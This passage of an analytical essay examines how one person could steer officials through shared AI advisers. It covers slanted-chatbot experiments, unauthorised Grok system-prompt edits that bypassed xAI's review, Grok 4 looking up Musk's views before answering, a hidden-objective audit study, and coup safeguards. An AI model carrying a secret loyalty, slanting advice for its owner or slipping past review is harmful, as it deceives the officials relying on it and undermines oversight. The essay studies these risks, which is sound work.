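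Politicians could still have changed their policies because they feared Murdoch's papers, whatever the papers' real effect. Murdoch strongly opposed adopting the euro, and Britain never adopted it. But most voters opposed it too, and the Treasury decided in 2003 that the economic case was too weak. The Leveson Inquiry did not find that Murdoch and Blair had made a deal.

Murdoch also lost on a decision that mattered greatly to his business. In 2010 his company tried to buy the 61 percent of BSkyB that it did not own. In July 2011 the public learned that one of his newspapers had hacked the phone of a murdered schoolgirl. Within days all the main parties supported a motion asking him to withdraw the bid, and he did. He had unusual access to several prime ministers and probably influenced some of their decisions, but he could not keep their support once it became embarrassing.

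### What control by one person would look like in the data

To apply Dahl's test of a ruling elite to one person, researchers would need a list of what that person wanted, recorded before the decisions were made. They could build one for Musk because his posts on X are an unusually full record of what he wanted and when. The list would have to include the many subjects on which he said little, since he may have stayed quiet about the decisions he was most likely to lose.

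Suppose someone took a clear position on 40 contested decisions and won 38. If he had a 50% chance of winning each one, he would do that well less than once in a billion tries. But he might have won so often because he agreed with the party in power. If people with the same opinions and no money or connections were on the winning side in 36 of the 40, his money and connections would explain at most a couple of his wins.

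The most convincing evidence would come from decisions on which he disagreed with his usual allies, because their own preferences could not explain the result. If he were a hidden patron, investigators would need private messages or payments that showed what he had asked for and whether officials had already planned to do it. It would also be strong evidence of control if ministers and legislators repeatedly reversed themselves soon after he changed his mind, on unrelated subjects and to their own disadvantage.

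## Who controls the AI systems that officials and armies use

At the end of August 2026, the Pentagon gave its staff access to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, for unclassified work. When Musk used donations, threats and public posts to influence legislators, they usually knew what he wanted and could decide whether to go along with it. Someone who shapes an AI adviser's answers could influence officials without their knowing. If thousands of officials used the same model, that person would not have to approach any of them.

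### One adviser for many officials

A developer can shape a model's answers by training it on chosen examples, which takes time, or by changing its system prompt, the instructions it receives before every conversation. One engineer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, and the change affects everyone who uses the model afterwards.

Suppose a parliament has 101 members who vote independently, each with a 50 percent chance of supporting a bill. They all consult one model, and a slant in its advice raises each member's chance to 55 percent. The bill's chance of passing rises from 50 to 84 percent, although few members would notice the influence. If each had started at 40 percent, the same five-point increase would raise the bill's chance only from 2 to 16 percent, and the advice would not change the votes of members who always follow their party. Slanted advice would therefore matter most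 on close votes without a party line, and in decisions that officials make alone, such as which contractor to hire.

A lobbyist usually works on one subject, but officials may ask an AI adviser about everything from taxes to troop movements. That breadth brings the adviser's owner closer to control, but he would also need to know whether slanting its answers was working. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. An owner who can change a model's answers but can't see what officials ask or do afterwards is missing part of that loop. They also point out that people can lose control without anyone else gaining it. For example, a ministry that relied on slanted figures might govern badly without doing what the owner wanted.

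Ordinary chatbots also don't push everyone in the same direction. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people discussed a range of decisions with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user was already inclined to do. Two ministers who disagreed could therefore both become more confident in their own views, and someone who wanted them to agree would have to train this tendency out of the model.

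### Experiments with slanted advice

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested politically slanted chatbot advice on 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans. Each participant played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They made a first allocation, discussed it with a chatbot and then made a final one. The researchers had secretly instructed some chatbots to argue as liberals and others as conservatives, and had left the rest neutral.

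People moved towards the chatbot's side even when it opposed their party. The table shows the average change in each area's share of the budget, in percentage points.

| Area | Democrats with a conservative chatbot | Republicans with a liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

After a short conversation, these Democrats would have taken about $8.4 million of a $100 million budget from education and welfare. The two largest shifts in each column are statistically significant compared with changes among people who used the neutral chatbot, but the two smaller ones are not.

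About 54 percent of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognised the slant. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising it protected them, although the study may have been too small to detect a difference. The slant would also be hard to catch by checking facts, because an adviser can stress some considerations over others without saying anything false. The chatbots used similar persuasive techniques whichever side they took, but they stressed different considerations, such as security or fairness.

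In a separate task on obscure policies, even the neutral chatbot shifted both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on topics that liberals usually support. A developer that supplies a whole government may therefore push officials one way without intending to. According to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), most larger models lean slightly left on average, but models differ, and a single model can lean right on immigration and left on reproductive rights.

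The participants were not real mayors and had no staff to consult. The researchers also used an old model, GPT-3.5, and measured only immediate effects.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donation decisions did not differ between the three conditions. AI did raise donations in Hackenburg's experiment, where that was its task. Ordinary advice may lead some people to give more and others to give less, leaving the average unchanged. If so, officials' trust in an AI adviser gives its owner influence only when the owner makes it argue for a particular decision.

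Publicity about the owner may weaken that influence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), respondents read about the political donations and remarks of OpenAI's chief executive before a conversation with ChatGPT meant to correct a misconception they held about economics. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. Fisher's participants had no such warning beforehand, which may be why noticing the slant did not help them. If that is right, Musk's well-known politics make Grok a poor tool for influencing Democrats, and an owner who kept quiet about his views would be more dangerous.

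### How much governments already use AI

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. The same month, the US government's purchasing agency arranged for federal agencies to use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for $1 or less each. Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government. In September the House of Representatives began giving its staff access to Microsoft's Copilot.

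The largest known example of a shared adviser is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. For almost nine months after it opened in December 2025, Google's Gemini was the only chatbot on it. More than 1.7 million of the department's roughly three million staff used the platform in that time, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. That figure includes anyone who tried it, so it doesn't show how many people rely on its advice. The department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August, and said including Grok would help it avoid depending on one supplier.

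Pentagon staff use GenAI.mil for planning, policy, logistics and administration rather than for firing weapons. Some of that work still affects who controls the government. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials using the platform to write reports to Congress, which oversees them. If congressional staff then summarised those reports with the same model, its developer would have shaped both what the Pentagon told Congress and what members read.

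A government can depend on fewer AI developers than its list of suppliers suggests. RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT і Grok заходять у Пентагон* names OpenAI, xAI, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia and Reflection AI as companies the Pentagon has turned to. But some of these mainly supply chips or computing services, and Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models. A House aide who checks Copilot's answer against ChatGPT's might therefore be comparing closely related models.

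### Who can change a model or withhold it

Several incidents in 2025 showed how easily a few people could change Grok's answers:

- In February, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it.
- In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and said that someone had got round its review process.
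- In July, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI said that a code update had left it too ready to copy the views in users' posts for 16 hours.
- Later that month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. xAI said that the model had reasoned that it should align itself with the company's views, and changed its instructions.

Nobody has established that Musk ordered any of these changes. The May incident is the most relevant to the shared-adviser argument, because one unauthorised edit affected a great many conversations. The edit was so crude that users noticed it within hours, whereas almost half of Fisher's participants did not notice a slant even after discussing a budget with the chatbot. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, which lets outsiders check for a planted instruction but not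 for a slant that comes from training. In the same month that Grok praised Hitler, the Pentagon awarded xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

A developer can also decide who gets a capability. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it restricted the model's strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers, much as Anthropic had limited access to Mythos. This makes it harder for criminals to misuse the model, but a government outside the group may have no way to appeal.

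Boards of directors could check an executive who misused this power, but in some companies the executive has most of the shareholder votes. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta's shares but has about 61 percent of the votes, so he can replace the directors. Musk has most of the votes in SpaceX, which now owns xAI. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no shares in the company can choose most of the board. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, its chief executive, in November 2023, but it could not keep him out once most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

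### When a government and a developer disagree

A head of state can influence a developer's models without owning the company, by setting the conditions for selling to the government. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Such a rule might reduce the kind of slant that Fisher tested, but it also gives influence to whoever decides what counts as neutral. Governments also run their own chatbots. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes an order of 29 September 2026 that made an AI chatbot the public's way into federal services through America.gov.

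The most serious dispute so far began when the Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It said such surveillance violated fundamental rights and AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two different laws, and Trump banned its products across the government.

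The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked the government-wide ban. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work.

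The appeals court was worried about a company's power over the state. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to block national security work the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He accepted that the company might have noble intentions but held that the law was concerned with its actions, not its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not treat a contractor's honest, open restrictions as a supply chain risk, in a passage quoted by Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

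Each side's concern is reasonable. A company that nobody elected can stop an elected government from doing something legal if it can build limits into the software an army depends on. But if a president can punish any developer that sets limits, he can eventually get systems that never refuse his orders. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials, who had served under presidents of both parties, made the second argument to the court in October. They wrote that the ruling would let this and future administrations punish "any company that falls out of favor".

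Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The Trump administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

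Meanwhile, the Pentagon has turned to other developers. GenAI.mil now offers three chatbots, up from one, but the department has excluded the developer that publicly refused its terms. A government can therefore add suppliers and still have fewer that are willing to refuse its terms.

### What each safeguard would stop

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends safeguards for both developers and governments. These safeguards protect against different people, and most depend on someone who could remove them.

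| Safeguard | What it would make harder | Who could remove it or get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent suppliers | A company head slanting or cutting off a government's AI | The government that chooses the suppliers |
| Rules that AI must obey the law and refuse to help with a coup | Illegal orders from a head of state or a company head | The developer, or a government that buys elsewhere |
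| Audits for secret loyalties | A company head hiding a loyalty to himself | A developer that limits what auditors can see |
| Limits on executives' access | A company head using an unrestricted model or secretly altering one | An executive who controls the board |
| Outside evaluators | A developer claiming that an unsafe model is safe | The developer, if evaluation is voluntary |

Having several suppliers would reduce a slanted adviser's effect but not eliminate it. If only a third of the members in the parliament of 101 used the slanted model and the rest used honest ones, the bill's chance of passing would fall from 84 percent to about 63 percent. This works only if the other models don't share the slant, and adding suppliers wouldn't remove a slant that all the models got from similar training data. It also wouldn't protect against a president who tells every supplier to obey him. For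 that reason, Forethought also wants a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. In the United States, such a rule would have to limit the commander-in-chief, who would probably fight it.

A contract that permits all lawful uses prevents the developer from refusing anything legal, while Forethought's rule that AI must follow the law requires the AI to refuse anything illegal. A government could accept both, but in a crisis somebody still has to decide what the law allows, often before any court has ruled. If the model follows the opinion of the president's own lawyers, the rule will prevent very little. If it applies its own interpretation instead, its developer will in effect have decided how the army interprets the constitution.

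Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document on how the company's Claude models should behave, asks for more than obedience to the law. It says that illegitimate power grabs have historically needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands". Claude should refuse to help with such a power grab even if Anthropic asks. This directly addresses the worry that automation removes the people who might refuse.

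Claude's refusal would still be easier to remove than the refusal of thousands of soldiers, because every copy of Claude has the same training and one change to that training could affect them all. Anthropic can also rewrite the document, which covers its general models but not every specialised one.

Whether an audit finds a secret loyalty depends heavily on what the auditors can see. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the team that could only talk to the model failed. Forethought recommends that auditors examine the training data and code as well as the model, but a government that buys access to a chatbot would normally see neither the data nor the code.

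False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose one model in a thousand has a secret loyalty, and an audit catches 90 percent of the disloyal models but also flags 5 percent of the honest ones. The audit would raise about 50 false alarms for every disloyal model. A company head who knew that an alarm was real could plausibly dismiss it as false, so auditors would need follow-up tests that he couldn't stop.

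Limits on executives' access would help prevent what happened at xAI in May 2025, when one person got round its review process. Forethought recommends security strong enough to stop even senior executives from using unrestricted models or inserting secret loyalties. Such security might require several people to approve any change to a model, and a record that nobody in the company could delete. But a founder with most of the votes could replace the people whose approval he needed. The protection would be stronger if an outside organisation held the record and could publish it.

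Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to taking power, but argues that the safeguards would still reduce the risk because some people consider a power grab only when they see an easy opportunity. It also argues that nobody can unilaterally remove technically enforced terms of service. The dispute over Claude suggests a limit to that argument, since the government could drop Anthropic as a supplier without having to remove its terms.

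Forethought favours sharing AI widely and also recommends that legislatures build their own technical expertise. A head of state could not easily undo either measure, because he would have to take tools and expertise away from people who already had them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives included Zuckerberg, Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Their companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.

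The accord is voluntary. It creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, so each company can choose who examines it, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies may still find it embarrassing to drop a public commitment, and the accord's text allows that governments may later turn the measures into law.

After the companies met with administration officials on 3 December, the White House announced that they would form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have their board committees meet by the same date.

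These measures could make it harder for a company head to hide something, depending on what the auditors look for. The accord focuses on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. An auditor could test for all of these without checking whether a model was secretly loyal to the chief executive. Independent committees will also have less authority at companies where one person can replace the board.

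The accord gives even less protection against a head of state, because it covers how companies develop and release AI rather than how governments use it. A company could meet every commitment in the accord and still sell the army a system that followed the president's orders even when they were illegal.
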